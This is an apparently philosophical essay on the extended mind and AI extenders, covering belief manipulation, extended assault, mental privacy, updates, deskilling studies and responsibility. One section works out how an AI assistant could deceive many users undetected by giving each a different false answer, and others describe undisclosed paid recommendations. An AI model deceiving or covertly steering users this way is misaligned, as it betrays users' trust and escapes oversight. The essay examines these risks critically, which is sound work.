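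By replacing "53rd Street" with "43rd Street", the intruder seems to have both erased a belief and implanted one. But Otto never consciously endorsed the new address, so the forged entry fails Clark and Chalmers's condition of past endorsement. If we keep that condition, the entry is not his belief, and the intruder has only erased one. If we drop it, as Clark later did, anyone can give Otto a belief by writing in his notebook while he sleeps. That is a reason to keep the condition, despite Rupert's objection.

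Carter's own examples involve companies, not intruders. He imagines that Otto has willingly had a memory device connected to his brain. The device stores information online and returns it when Otto tries to recall it. Otto later gets a newer model that also organises his ideas.

| What the device does | Kind of manipulation | Why Carter objects |
|---|---|---|
| An update adds public holidays to Otto's calendar without telling him | Implanting | Otto's faculties played no part |
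| An update keeps adding suggestions, such as which shops are open late, after he agreed to it in a hurry | Implanting | He had no proper chance to consider it |
| An update deletes what an algorithm treats as clutter, such as cancelled plans and old weather | Erasing | The company did not make clear how the algorithm chooses |
| The newer model connects his ideas for him, which interferes with his own insights | Blocking | He loses insights that he would otherwise have had |

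Carter's verdict on the public holidays seems too harsh. Printed diaries also list public holidays, and nobody thinks the printer has violated the buyer's freedom of thought. Carter's test also covers only beliefs that a person cannot easily give up, and nothing in the example stops Otto from deleting a holiday. The deletions are more worrying because they are harder to notice. An entry that Otto doesn't recognise may make him suspicious, but a deleted entry leaves no sign that it was there, unlike a page torn out of a paper notebook, which leaves a ragged edge.

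Carter does not count every outside influence as manipulation. In the television series *Almost Human*, holograms on buildings show passers-by personalised advertisements. He thinks these only nudge people, who remain free to ignore them. This distinction is harder to apply when the influence comes through an extender that the person believes automatically. Suppose the woman going to the clinic asks her assistant for the best way there, and it names a taxi firm that has paid for the mention. If it doesn't tell her about the payment, she doesn't know there is an advertisement to ignore.

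### Assault or damage to property

Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, develop Clark and Chalmers's remark about interfering with someone's surroundings into an argument about assault:

1. Intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental or other faculties is personal assault.
2. External devices can be part of what makes up a person's mental faculties, if she has integrated them properly.
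3. So intentionally compromising an integrated device plausibly counts as personal assault.

The argument applies the parity principle to ethics by giving a part of the mind the same protection inside and outside the skull. Carter and Palermos support the first premise with a precedent in UK law, under which bodily injury may include injury to the parts of the body responsible for a person's "mental and other faculties". They take this to mean that a part's function matters more than what it is made of. But the precedent refers to parts of the body, and a notebook isn't one. They anticipate the objection that the people who wrote such definitions never imagined that a person could include anything beyond the body, and reply that technology may force us to reconsider.

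Someone who holds the embedded view would reject the second premise, which Carter and Palermos do not try to prove. They do say that integration requires the person and the device to continually affect each other. A familiar laptop, a telescope and a blind person's cane meet this requirement, but a list of phone numbers stored in a phone does not, because the person only looks things up in it. Otto's notebook is a difficult case for them. They allow that someone in the seventeenth century who carried a quill, ink and paper everywhere might have qualified, but an address that Otto looks up is hard to distinguish from a number in a phone.

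This list includes the cane, so the argument also covers bodily tools. If wrecking a laptop can be an assault on its owner, breaking a blind man's cane can be one too.

Carter and Palermos illustrate the argument with two men who install the same program, which a hacker has infected and which disables both laptops. The first man's laptop is new. The second man has used his for two years and has arranged its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he works. Carter and Palermos hold that the hacker has assaulted the second man but only damaged the first man's property.

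One act can have such different results, since the same push may bruise one person and cripple another. The difficulty is with the word "intentional", because a hacker who hides a malicious program in a popular download doesn't know how long each victim has owned his laptop, so it is unclear whether he intends to harm anyone's faculties. It also seems odd that he commits a more serious kind of offence against someone who has spent longer adjusting his settings. An embedded theorist can explain the difference more simply by saying that the second man depended more on his laptop and will take longer to recover.

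Carter and Palermos's other example is Neil Harbisson, a British artist who was born unable to see colours. A device fixed to his skull turns colours into sounds. He has worn it since 2004, when he persuaded the UK passport agency to let him keep it on in his photograph by arguing that it was part of his body. In 2012, police officers at a demonstration thought he was filming them and tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos imagine that the officers had damaged the device so that it mixed up the colours he heard, without injuring the rest of him. They think calling this damage to property would be mere prejudice in favour of biology.

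Many people would probably agree with them about Harbisson. But pulling at something fixed to a man's skull is force against his body on any view, and it is hard to ignore that when judging the imagined case. The device also extends a sense rather than his memory or reasoning. If this is one of the most convincing examples of extended assault, devices that extend the body support the idea at least as much as devices that extend thinking.

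An obvious objection is that people can replace a device but not a part of the brain. Carter and Palermos answer that, by this reasoning, cutting off an arm would count as property damage if bionic limbs ever worked as well as natural ones. They add that the brain adapts to a device, so a person who loses a future device may need something like physiotherapy to get used to a new one. They concede that, for now, a person with a good backup can often restore a laptop within hours, and they shift their concern to attacks on online accounts and backups. This concession helps the embedded view because it makes the seriousness of an attack depend on how hard it is to undo.

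Some people experience such attacks as personal. In a 2017 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the author says that a computer virus felt like an assault on him, although he accepted that it was an offence against his property. Ruiz Rivera, in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, considers whether extended cognition could gain support from fitting such ethical and legal judgements. The feeling alone is weak evidence, because people often feel violated after a burglary without usually concluding that the house was part of their mind.

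Carter and Palermos claim only that extended assault deserves serious consideration, which seems right. People with dementia or brain damage may rely on a phone in place of their memory, and a court applying ordinary property law could badly underestimate what losing it means for them. A court could take that loss into account without deciding where the mind ends, for instance by giving a harsher sentence for stealing an aid that someone needs than for stealing a spare.

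### Who may read the extension

An intruder who reads Otto's notebook without changing it gives Otto no false beliefs, but learns where Otto will go if he wants to see an exhibition. On the extended view, the intruder has read part of Otto's mind. Clowes and colleagues replace the notebook with a portable device that keeps its contents online. A company, a hacker or a government agency could then watch Otto's entries from another country as he makes them.

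An AI assistant reveals even more, because its records include what its user was wondering about, whereas Otto's notebook contains only what he decided to keep. When the woman asks how to get to the clinic, the company that runs the assistant can learn that she is going there and roughly when. If she then asks what a test result means, the company can also learn why she is going.

Orestis Palermos, one of the two philosophers who made the assault argument, proposed in 2023 that only the extended person should have access to the contents of an extended mind. In a review of Palermos's later book, *Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, Capriati (2026) says Palermos argues that accepting extended minds means rethinking mental privacy, mental integrity and personal integrity. Capriati worries that doing so could treat different things as too similar.

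Clowes and colleagues raise two objections to the access rule, both about shared extenders such as the art guide that draws on DBpedia. A private copy of DBpedia would protect nobody, because anyone could learn what it said by reading the public version. The copy would also lose the many readers who find mistakes. Palermos could reply that the rule should protect the record of which entries a person consults and leave the entries public. Libraries similarly put books on open shelves but keep borrowers' records confidential.

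The other objection is that the cloud company's employee would have to watch customers closely to find out which files were part of their minds. The company could probably avoid this by treating every customer's files as private, but then it would not matter which files were part of anyone's mind. Someone who holds the embedded view could support the same policy for the same reasons.

Some extenders also have to share information with other people to do part of their job. Vold and Hernández-Orallo imagine Lewis, a ten-year-old boy with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, whose device monitors his movements, speech and gaze and sends reports to his teachers and family. Yet they also say that accessing the information stored in an AI extender would be like reading a person's brain. If so, Lewis's teachers are doing something like reading his brain, and someone has to decide how much they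 should see and when he is old enough to refuse.

A firm can use people's data to influence them even after removing their names. Clowes and colleagues describe an imaginary firm, Mass Analytica, that keeps its promise to anonymise its users' data. It then uses the data to train a system that predicts which kinds of voters are easy to influence, and tries to sway an election, partly by influencing the same users. Nobody at the firm needs to know what any particular person believes. The firm harms a user through what it learns about people like her, so a rule that protects only her own files would not prevent the harm.

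### What the law protects

Courts have given phones strong protection without deciding that they are part of the mind. In *Riley v. California* (2014), police stopped David Riley for a traffic violation, searched his phone without a warrant and found evidence against him. American law allowed officers making an arrest to search whatever the person had within reach, such as his pockets. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this rule did not extend to searching phones. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars "might conclude they were an important feature of human anatomy".

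Carter and Palermos consider the ruling a step in the right direction, though they say that neither it nor any precedent treats harming a phone as assault. The ruling does not depend on Roberts's remark, even though the remark sounds like support for the extended mind. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in a separate opinion that phones hold information that nobody would previously have carried on paper. That is a good reason to require a warrant even if a phone is only a place to store a large number of records. The ruling restrains the police but does not stop a company from reading what its customers have agreed to let it read.

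European law deals more directly with companies. Carter connects his example of the deleted memories to a dispute over the EU's 2018 data protection rules. Some lawyers think the rules give people a right to an explanation when an algorithm alone makes a decision that affects them, but others disagree. An explanation would help Otto find out why an entry had disappeared, but he would first have to notice it was missing.

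### Updates and withdrawals

The company behind an AI extender already has access to it, while an intruder would first have to get at the notebook. Vold and Hernández-Orallo therefore demand that manufacturers get the user's informed consent before updating a product, withdrawing it or looking at any data. They say that, on a strict interpretation of the extended mind thesis, changing an AI extender is comparable to changing the brain. They also want the rules for such products to be at least as strict as those for drugs.

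Their example of someone who might need this protection is Helen, an 80-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. Her glasses label objects, warn her of hazards and recognise her family's faces. An update that made the glasses confuse her son with a stranger could frighten her or put her in danger, and she might not be able to tell that the glasses were at fault. But her illness could make it hard for her to give informed consent, so someone else might have to decide for her.

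Clowes and colleagues think a general requirement of consent goes too far. In their example, a woman wears a display that gives her facts about women's basketball. The manufacturer finds and fixes a bug that made some of the facts wrong. On the extended view, the manufacturer has changed her beliefs without asking. But she uses the display because she wants the facts to be right, so she has no reason to object, and leaving the bug in place would be worse.

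They also doubt that the manufacturer should have to notify her, because it would need her contact details, and her privacy is safest if it doesn't know who she is. This problem seems easy to solve, since the display can show a notice the next time she switches it on, without the manufacturer learning who is reading it.

Even an improvement can make the results worse if the user has learned to work around the old faults. Suppose the translator's program gets 90 of every 100 sentences right, and she knows its habits well enough to correct eight of the ten errors. Together they get 98 right. An update then fixes eight of the old errors but introduces three new ones, so the program alone now gets 95 right. If she corrects the two remaining old errors but does not suspect the new ones, together they get only 97 right. Notice of the update would let her look for new kinds of mistakes, which is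 a good reason to give it even when nobody would refuse the update.

Users may not really be able to refuse an update, because apps rely on other services that change, and an old version may stop working. Many updates also fix security flaws, and a company that waited for every user's consent would leave some users exposed to the intruders that the consent rule is supposed to keep out.

A more workable rule would treat corrections and changes of purpose differently. The basketball fan could agree in advance to anything that makes the facts more accurate, but the manufacturer would have to ask her again before adding betting advice. Carter's example of the hurried update shows how easily advance consent can become meaningless, so the fan would need time to decide and a way to change her mind. An outsider would also have to check which changes were really corrections, since the manufacturer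 has an interest in calling every change a correction.

Withdrawing an extender raises a different problem, because the old version may have suited some people better than anything that replaces it. Clowes and colleagues imagine a company that tests a memory app on people with Alzheimer's disease, who come to rely on it. The company then changes the app so that it can help millions of people, and can no longer afford to maintain the original. The company is allowed to abandon the testers if only the total benefit matters, but not if they have a right to keep what has become part of their minds.

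Leaving the testers without help would be cruel, but a right to permanent maintenance might stop anyone from testing such apps. The company could instead agree before the trial to support the testers for a fixed period and help them move to something else.

Companies have already withdrawn AI systems from large numbers of users. In 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model that Shaw and Nave had used. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that this affected an estimated 800,000 users and that many protested. It also reports that China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services forbid companies to engineer emotional dependence. Major platforms responded by removing their companion functions, which cut millions of users off from the conversations they had built up. In this case, a government caused the interference to protect users.

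Bye and Kuhlmann argue that a company or government owes users a justification in proportion to what it takes away from them, even if an AI system only supports a person's thinking without being part of it. This argument is more persuasive than one that depends on the extended mind, because it still holds if the embedded view is right. Bye and Kuhlmann also object that institutions too readily treat users' complaints as signs of delusion. Users' accounts do deserve a hearing, since users know best what an extender did for them, but a sincere account can still be mistaken. The ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest that people may value conversations that misled them, so their wish to keep a system does not show that it was good for them.

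### An extension with someone else's aims

A provider can also interfere without changing the product, because it may have built in its own aims from the start. Stronge (2026), in *The ethics of extension*, complains that discussions of the extended mind leave out the companies that decide what a phone is and does. He asks what it means to pay a monthly rent for access to part of one's mind, or to find advertisements in it, which is McLuhan's worry about leased senses applied to phones.

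Hernández-Orallo and Vold suggest that the pursuit of profit and users' reluctance to make an effort may lead companies to take over tasks faster than users gain any ability from the arrangement. Users would then lose control without anyone having planned it. Clowes and colleagues give an example with a clearer motive. A person who has decided to go on a diet has an AI extender that learned his tastes from his past behaviour. It keeps showing him takeaway offers and pictures of a chicken dish he used to order, and even has a pizza delivered.

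The person in this example at least knows what he wants and can see that the extender is working against it. He would find it harder to notice a problem if the extender helped him with his diet but always recommended one company's meals. He would lose weight, as he had hoped, and would have little reason to wonder what else he might have eaten. An extension can therefore be reliable and still serve someone else's interests, so testing whether it gives right answers is not enough. The user would also have to compare it with extenders that have different owners.

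Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the wrong answers they were given, which suggests that an operator could have a lot of influence. But each puzzle had one right answer, whereas someone choosing a meal or a political party already has preferences. Those preferences may make her harder to mislead, or less likely to notice an attempt to mislead her.

Stronge wants governments to fund public alternatives, encourage cooperative ownership and support AI systems that run on the user's own device. Running the assistant locally would deal with several of these problems, since the company would not need to see the user's questions and could not suddenly change the program. The user would then have to install security updates herself or trust someone else to do it. Public ownership is a less certain remedy, because a state that runs people's assistants has no advertisements to sell but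 may still want to know what they ask.

Stronge acknowledges that the same argument applies to the streets and buildings people move through. A private company that owns a town centre can decide where people walk and sit, even though it doesn't alter the notebooks they use to think.

### How sabotage of a hand tool compares

A hand tool differs most from an AI extender in how much other people can read from it. A cane's worn handle may show that its owner is left-handed, but the cane keeps no record of where he has been. Someone could learn that only by following him, which takes time and may attract his attention.

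Changing a tool is a closer comparison. A saboteur can saw halfway through a cane, and a man who leans on it may fall before he notices the damage. That can easily be worse than walking to the wrong street. But the saboteur has to get hold of the cane, he harms one person, and the cut remains as evidence. An intruder who alters Otto's paper notebook faces the same limits, and Otto may notice that the handwriting isn't his.

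A dishonest manufacturer could sabotage 10,000 canes by using weak wood, but it could not alter them after selling them, and the first few accidents would warn everyone else. A software provider, or a hacker who gets into its systems, can change the software, observe the results and reverse the change. Some implants have the same weakness, although they are inside the body.

An alteration that reaches many people is usually harder to hide, because more of them can notice it. If each of n people independently has a probability p of noticing, the probability that nobody does is

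(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose someone falsifies one entry in a public database, and each reader has a one in 1,000 chance of noticing. If anyone who notices reports it, the false entry has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving one reader, about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000, and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

An AI assistant can avoid this by giving each of 10,000 people a different false answer. Each answer then has only one reader and a 99.9 per cent chance of going unnoticed. About ten people would still notice a mistake, but each would see only one, of a kind that assistants often make by accident. They would have no reason to connect their mistakes unless they compared answers or someone inspected the system.

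Theft can be worse for a cane user than for a phone owner. The owner of a stolen phone can often restore its contents from a backup the same evening, but a blind man whose cane is stolen in the street is in danger at once.

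## Losing abilities to the extension

Someone who loses her phone may find that she can no longer do things she did well before she owned one. Plato raised a similar worry about writing in the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers his inventions to King Thamus and recommends writing as a drug for memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that inventors are poor judges of what their inventions will do. He predicts that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and become forgetful. They will also pick up a lot of information without being taught, and will seem wise while knowing very little.

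Thamus fears both that people will lose an ability they already have and that they will never acquire real knowledge. The common observation that we know his complaint only because Plato wrote it down doesn't refute it, since someone can depend on a thing and still be right about its drawbacks. Thamus may even have been right about memory. Hardly anyone now learns a long epic by heart, although the reason could be that few people want to. But he ignores what readers gain, such as access to more knowledge than any one person could remember.

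Socrates adds that a written text can't answer questions and only repeats itself. An AI assistant can answer questions, but it may make the worry about false wisdom worse, because a person who can get a fluent explanation of anything at any moment may feel that she understands it.

### The person left without the extender

How much a weaker memory matters depends on how often people have to manage without their books. Hernández-Orallo and Vold see the danger as falling on people who lose their extender. While it works, it hides how far their own ability has fallen. They expect the risk to grow as AI offers more help, since people tend to avoid mental effort when they can. They therefore want regulators who certify an extender to check how well its users perform when it changes or stops, as well as while it is running.

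Suppose a person gets 60 tasks in 100 right before she adopts an extender, 85 with it, and 50 after it is gone. Removal costs her 35 points. Of these, 25 are the help that the extender gave her, and 10 are atrophy. If the extender is available for a share p of her tasks, she does better on average than if she had never adopted it when

85p + 50(1 − p) > 60,

which simplifies to

p > (60 − 50)/(85 − 50) ≈ 0.29.

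So relying on the extender raises her average score if it is available more than about 29 per cent of the time. If her unaided ability did not atrophy, the threshold would be zero, because she would lose nothing by using the extender whenever she could. If her unaided score fell to 20, the threshold would rise to about 62 per cent.

The calculation applies to someone deciding whether to start using the extender. Once her unaided score has fallen to 50, she does better using it whenever it works than refusing it, however rarely it works. Stopping is harder than starting because, to get back to 60, she would have to practise without the extender and accept worse results in the meantime.

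An average also treats every task as equally important, which is misleading if the extender tends to fail in emergencies. This can easily happen, because one event may cause both the emergency and the failure. A flood that closes the usual roads may also bring down the phone network. Suppose 10 of her 1,000 tasks are emergencies, and the extender works for every routine task but fails in every emergency. It is available 99 per cent of the time, far above the threshold. Compared with someone who never adopted it, she fails at about 248 fewer routine tasks (roughly 149 instead of 396) but at one more emergency (5 instead of 4). She is much better off with the extender if the worst result is a missed appointment. But if one failed emergency does more harm than 248 routine failures, as it could for a ship's navigator, she would have done better without it.

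Practice can protect her. If doing one routine task in 20 unaided kept her own score at 60, she would fail at about 12 more routine tasks but one fewer emergency. Although this would lower her average score, it is worth doing if a failed emergency is more than about 12 times as bad as a routine failure.

Clark shares part of this concern. He told New Scientist that relying on memory aids and similar devices can lead people to rely on them even more, and he worries about what would happen if online services went down, for instance in a power cut. That would leave many people without their extenders at once, so someone who had lost her own ability might find that her neighbours had lost theirs too.

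### Skills that people never learn

Atrophy is a decline from a person's own earlier ability, so the term doesn't cover a loss that affects learners. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a subject takes a course with an AI assistant, then scores 30 on a test without it. Her ability has not atrophied, because she knows more than she did before the course. But if she would have scored 50 after taking the course without the assistant, using it lowered her score by 20 points. Researchers can detect this loss only by comparing her with similar people who learned without the assistant.

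*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison among nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. According to PsyPost, the experiment took place in about fifty classrooms at one large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the researchers work, describes the three groups. One had GPT Base, which resembled the ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which included material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

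Students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the control group on practice problems, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. When the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had a chatbot, while GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of this harm. Bastani and colleagues think the students with GPT Base had used it as a crutch.

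The availability calculation would be misleading here, because students solve practice problems mainly to learn from them, and getting more of them right does little to make up for learning less. If we set both of the control group's scores to 100, the threshold is (100 − 83)/(148 − 83), or about 26 per cent, so GPT Base would look worthwhile for any student who will usually have access to it.

GPT Tutor helped students more than GPT Base did during practice and did little harm afterwards, so more help doesn't have to mean less learning. We can't tell from this comparison how much the hints contributed, because teachers had also contributed material to GPT Tutor. Four sessions at one school are also too few to tell whether students would have found better ways to use GPT Base over a year.

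Other research also suggests that AI can help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 participants in four areas of mathematics, people who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for people who received no help. People who received hints from human tutors improved slightly less than those who received ChatGPT's, but the difference could have been due to chance. This result is compatible with the Turkish one, partly because no help is a lower standard of comparison than a textbook. According to FutureEd, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper of June 2026 that has not yet been peer-reviewed, found results in the same direction as the Turkish experiment.

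Adults learning at work may face the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

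The programmers with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 per cent difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 per cent. A summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50 per cent with the assistant and 67 per cent without it. The assistant did not make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it. But everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second.

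The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding and diagnosing errors in code. This may be because the programmers without AI got more practice at it. In screen recordings, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the users into six groups.

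| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a few questions, then left all the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
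| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The groups are too small to show that anyone who asks for explanations loses nothing. People also chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been better or keener programmers who would have done well anyway.

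The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure how much either group would remember a month later. The participants also had no job that depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect more harm to learning from newer coding agents, which need less human involvement than a chat assistant, but they did not test any. They also did not compare the assistant with help from a person, and a beginner who lets an experienced colleague write all her code probably doesn't learn much either.

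### Skills that experts lose

Showing that people lose a skill requires measuring it before and after they rely on the extender. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious places on the screen during the examination. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 59.1 per cent of patients with such a program and in 46.6 per cent without one.

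*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without these programs. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

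The review calls this an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence of such a loss. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The fall persisted after statistical adjustment for other factors, but adjustment can only account for differences that the researchers recorded.

A later trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth in the bowel, which may or may not be an adenoma).

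| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. The apparent lasting gain in their later rate of 36.3 per cent almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination. Some of the doctors with low rates did very few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

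Pedersen and colleagues point out a difference in design that may explain the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss might therefore be temporary. A separate study found that doctors move their eyes less when a program marks polyps for them. This habit of searching less could carry over to examinations without the program, then fade once doctors stop using it. If so, the Polish doctors could still recognise an adenoma but had got out of the habit of looking hard enough.

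The Norwegian result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp after AI relative to before runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as much as the Polish rate fell. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones.

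Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after AI was introduced, and the best doctors kept improving. However, doctors may have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could conceal some loss of skill. The evidence that people fail to learn is currently stronger than the evidence that experts lose what they know, because the researchers in the learning experiments decided who used AI and included control groups.

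### Clark's reply

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark replies to worries about AI by saying that it is our basic nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that draw on resources outside the body. He thinks recognising this should change how we see both the threats and the promise of AI. If people have always thought with things around them, it is strange to judge a person by what she can do without any tools, just as we do not usually assess an accountant without pencil and paper.

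The reply works well against the assumption that any fall in unaided ability is a harm. Someone who writes things down and remembers less may still be better off overall, a possibility Thamus failed to consider. Some of the results above also support optimism about hybrid systems. Students did better at practice problems with GPT Tutor and lost little once it was taken away, the Danish doctors found more adenomas with AI, and half of the programmers with an assistant learned about as much as those without one.

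But a long history of using external resources doesn't show that each new one is harmless. GPT Base and GPT Tutor both formed hybrid systems with the students who used them, but had very different effects on learning. Clark's point about human nature applies equally to both, so a school can't use it to choose between them.

It also leaves open which resources people can count on. Hernández-Orallo and Vold ask whether students should sit exams with their extenders, and whether job interviews should allow them. A sensible answer depends on the job. An accountant will always have a spreadsheet, so there is little point in testing her mental arithmetic. It makes sense to test a ship's navigator both with and without electronic aids, because she will still need to find the ship's position if they fail.

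### Weak legs and weak judgement

Bodily tools cause similar losses. Someone who drives everywhere may get out of breath on a hill she used to climb easily, and a joiner who has used a power saw for twenty years may cut a crooked line with a handsaw. An apprentice who starts on the power saw may never learn to cut straight by hand. McLuhan's talk of amputation was mostly about such cases.

Brey distinguishes tools that replace an organ from tools that work with it, so we would expect driving to weaken the legs more than cycling does. The programmers who had the assistant write all their code were like drivers, and those who asked it only about concepts were more like cyclists. What the user still has to do may matter more than whether the extender extends the body or thinking.

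Losing a mental ability could be worse than losing a physical one in one respect, because it may leave people unable to notice the tool's mistakes. A driver with weak legs can still see that her car is heading for a ditch, but a programmer who never learned to debug may be unable to tell whether an AI assistant's code is any good. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions with this in mind, since debugging is the skill people need to catch errors in AI-written code. The two groups differed most on debugging, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison.

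If this is right, a loss of judgement affects the user even while she has the extender, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold are wrong to say that only the person without it becomes unsafe. Suppose the extender in the earlier example gets 75 tasks in 100 right by itself, and its user corrects 10 of the other 25. Together they get 85 right. If her judgement weakens and she corrects only 5, they get 80. The availability threshold rises from 29 to 33 per cent, and she may not notice, since the extender works as it did before.

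This loss could matter in colonoscopy. A doctor has to find the adenomas that the program fails to mark, and using the program may be weakening her ability to spot them.

However, not every mental loss weakens judgement in this way. The woman who relies on her assistant to reach the clinic may forget how to plan a route, but she can still tell when she has arrived at the wrong building. A man who has forgotten his sister's phone number will know that his phone has the wrong one when a stranger answers.

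Losing a bodily skill can also weaken a person's ability to check the tool that replaced it. A person who drives in screws by hand feels how much force the wood will take. If he always uses a power driver, he may lose that feel, and then not notice that he has set the driver too high until it strips the hole. This problem arises when checking the extender requires the ability it has replaced. That is probably more common in thinking, because people usually check reasoning by reasoning, whereas they can check a car or a saw by looking at where it is going. So the concern is greater for extended thinking, but it is the same kind of concern that the power driver raises.

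People may also be more aware of these losses than Thamus feared. The programmers who had used AI rated their own learning lower than the others did, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports what 36 graduate students at an American university said about how they use language models. All but one used them. Students spoke of their skills decaying and of having to check the models' output, but they kept using them, partly because they feared falling behind colleagues who did.

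Such interviews cannot establish that anyone's skills had declined, or that the students' checks caught many errors. They do suggest that warning users about skill loss would repeat what many of them already believe. A programmer who knows she has become a poor judge of code can ask a colleague who still writes code herself, but only while she has such colleagues.

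## Who acts and who answers for the result

Suppose a programmer who has become a poor judge of code installs a program her AI assistant wrote, and it charges thousands of customers twice. She approved the program, a company built and sold the assistant, and her manager may have told her to work faster. The customers will want to know who is responsible.

Clowes and colleagues discuss unclear responsibility through two imaginary professionals. Janet is a recruitment consultant whose AI system turns out to discriminate between candidates, for example by sex or ethnicity. Anna is an architect who works out her designs with computer-aided design software.

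### Janet's blame and Anna's credit

If the embedded view is right, Janet used a mere tool, and a rather opaque one, so Clowes and colleagues think attention falls on its developer. On the extended view, they reach a different verdict:

1. Janet relies on the system in a way that makes it part of her mind.
2. We usually hold people responsible for the decisions their minds produce.
3. Her mind, including the system, produced the biased decisions.
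4. So Janet is responsible for them.

They support this with Anna's case. It would be odd to credit the software's creator with her designs, because they depend on her skill with the software and how she directs the flow of information between it and herself. An extended person who gets credit for good results should presumably also get blame for bad ones.

The second premise has exceptions even when everything happens inside the head. If a brain tumour makes a man violent, most people blame him less, although the violence comes from his own brain. So even if the system is part of Janet's mind, we still have to ask whether she could have known about the bias and done something about it.

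The embedded verdict doesn't follow either. A van driver who sets off knowing that his brakes are failing is to blame for the crash, though nobody thinks the van is part of him. If a mechanic had told him the brakes were sound, the mechanic would bear much of the blame. What the driver knew and could have done matters here too, so tools that extend the body already raise the problem of divided responsibility. Janet's case is harder mainly because a bias may be noticeable only across hundreds of decisions, while a driver notices failed brakes the first time he tries to slow down.

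Anna's choices and skill also explain her credit more simply than extension does. We credit a pianist, not the piano maker, for a performance because the music depends on the pianist's choices and skill. Someone who pedals a player piano, which reads the notes from a paper roll, gets much less credit. Likewise, if Anna typed "a library for a small town" and sent her client the first building the program proposed, she would deserve little credit for it, however much she relied on the program. Automatically endorsing the program's proposals would strengthen the case for calling it part of her mind but weaken her claim to have designed the library.

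Blame works differently from credit because people can deserve blame for what they fail to do. Anna would get little credit for a good library she hadn't examined, but plenty of blame if its roof fell in, since architects have a duty to check.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that whatever an extended person creates should belong to her alone, whereas partners share what they make. They worry that whoever owns the extender might claim her work. Their view is reasonable when Anna draws with the software, but less obviously so when she sends off the first library.

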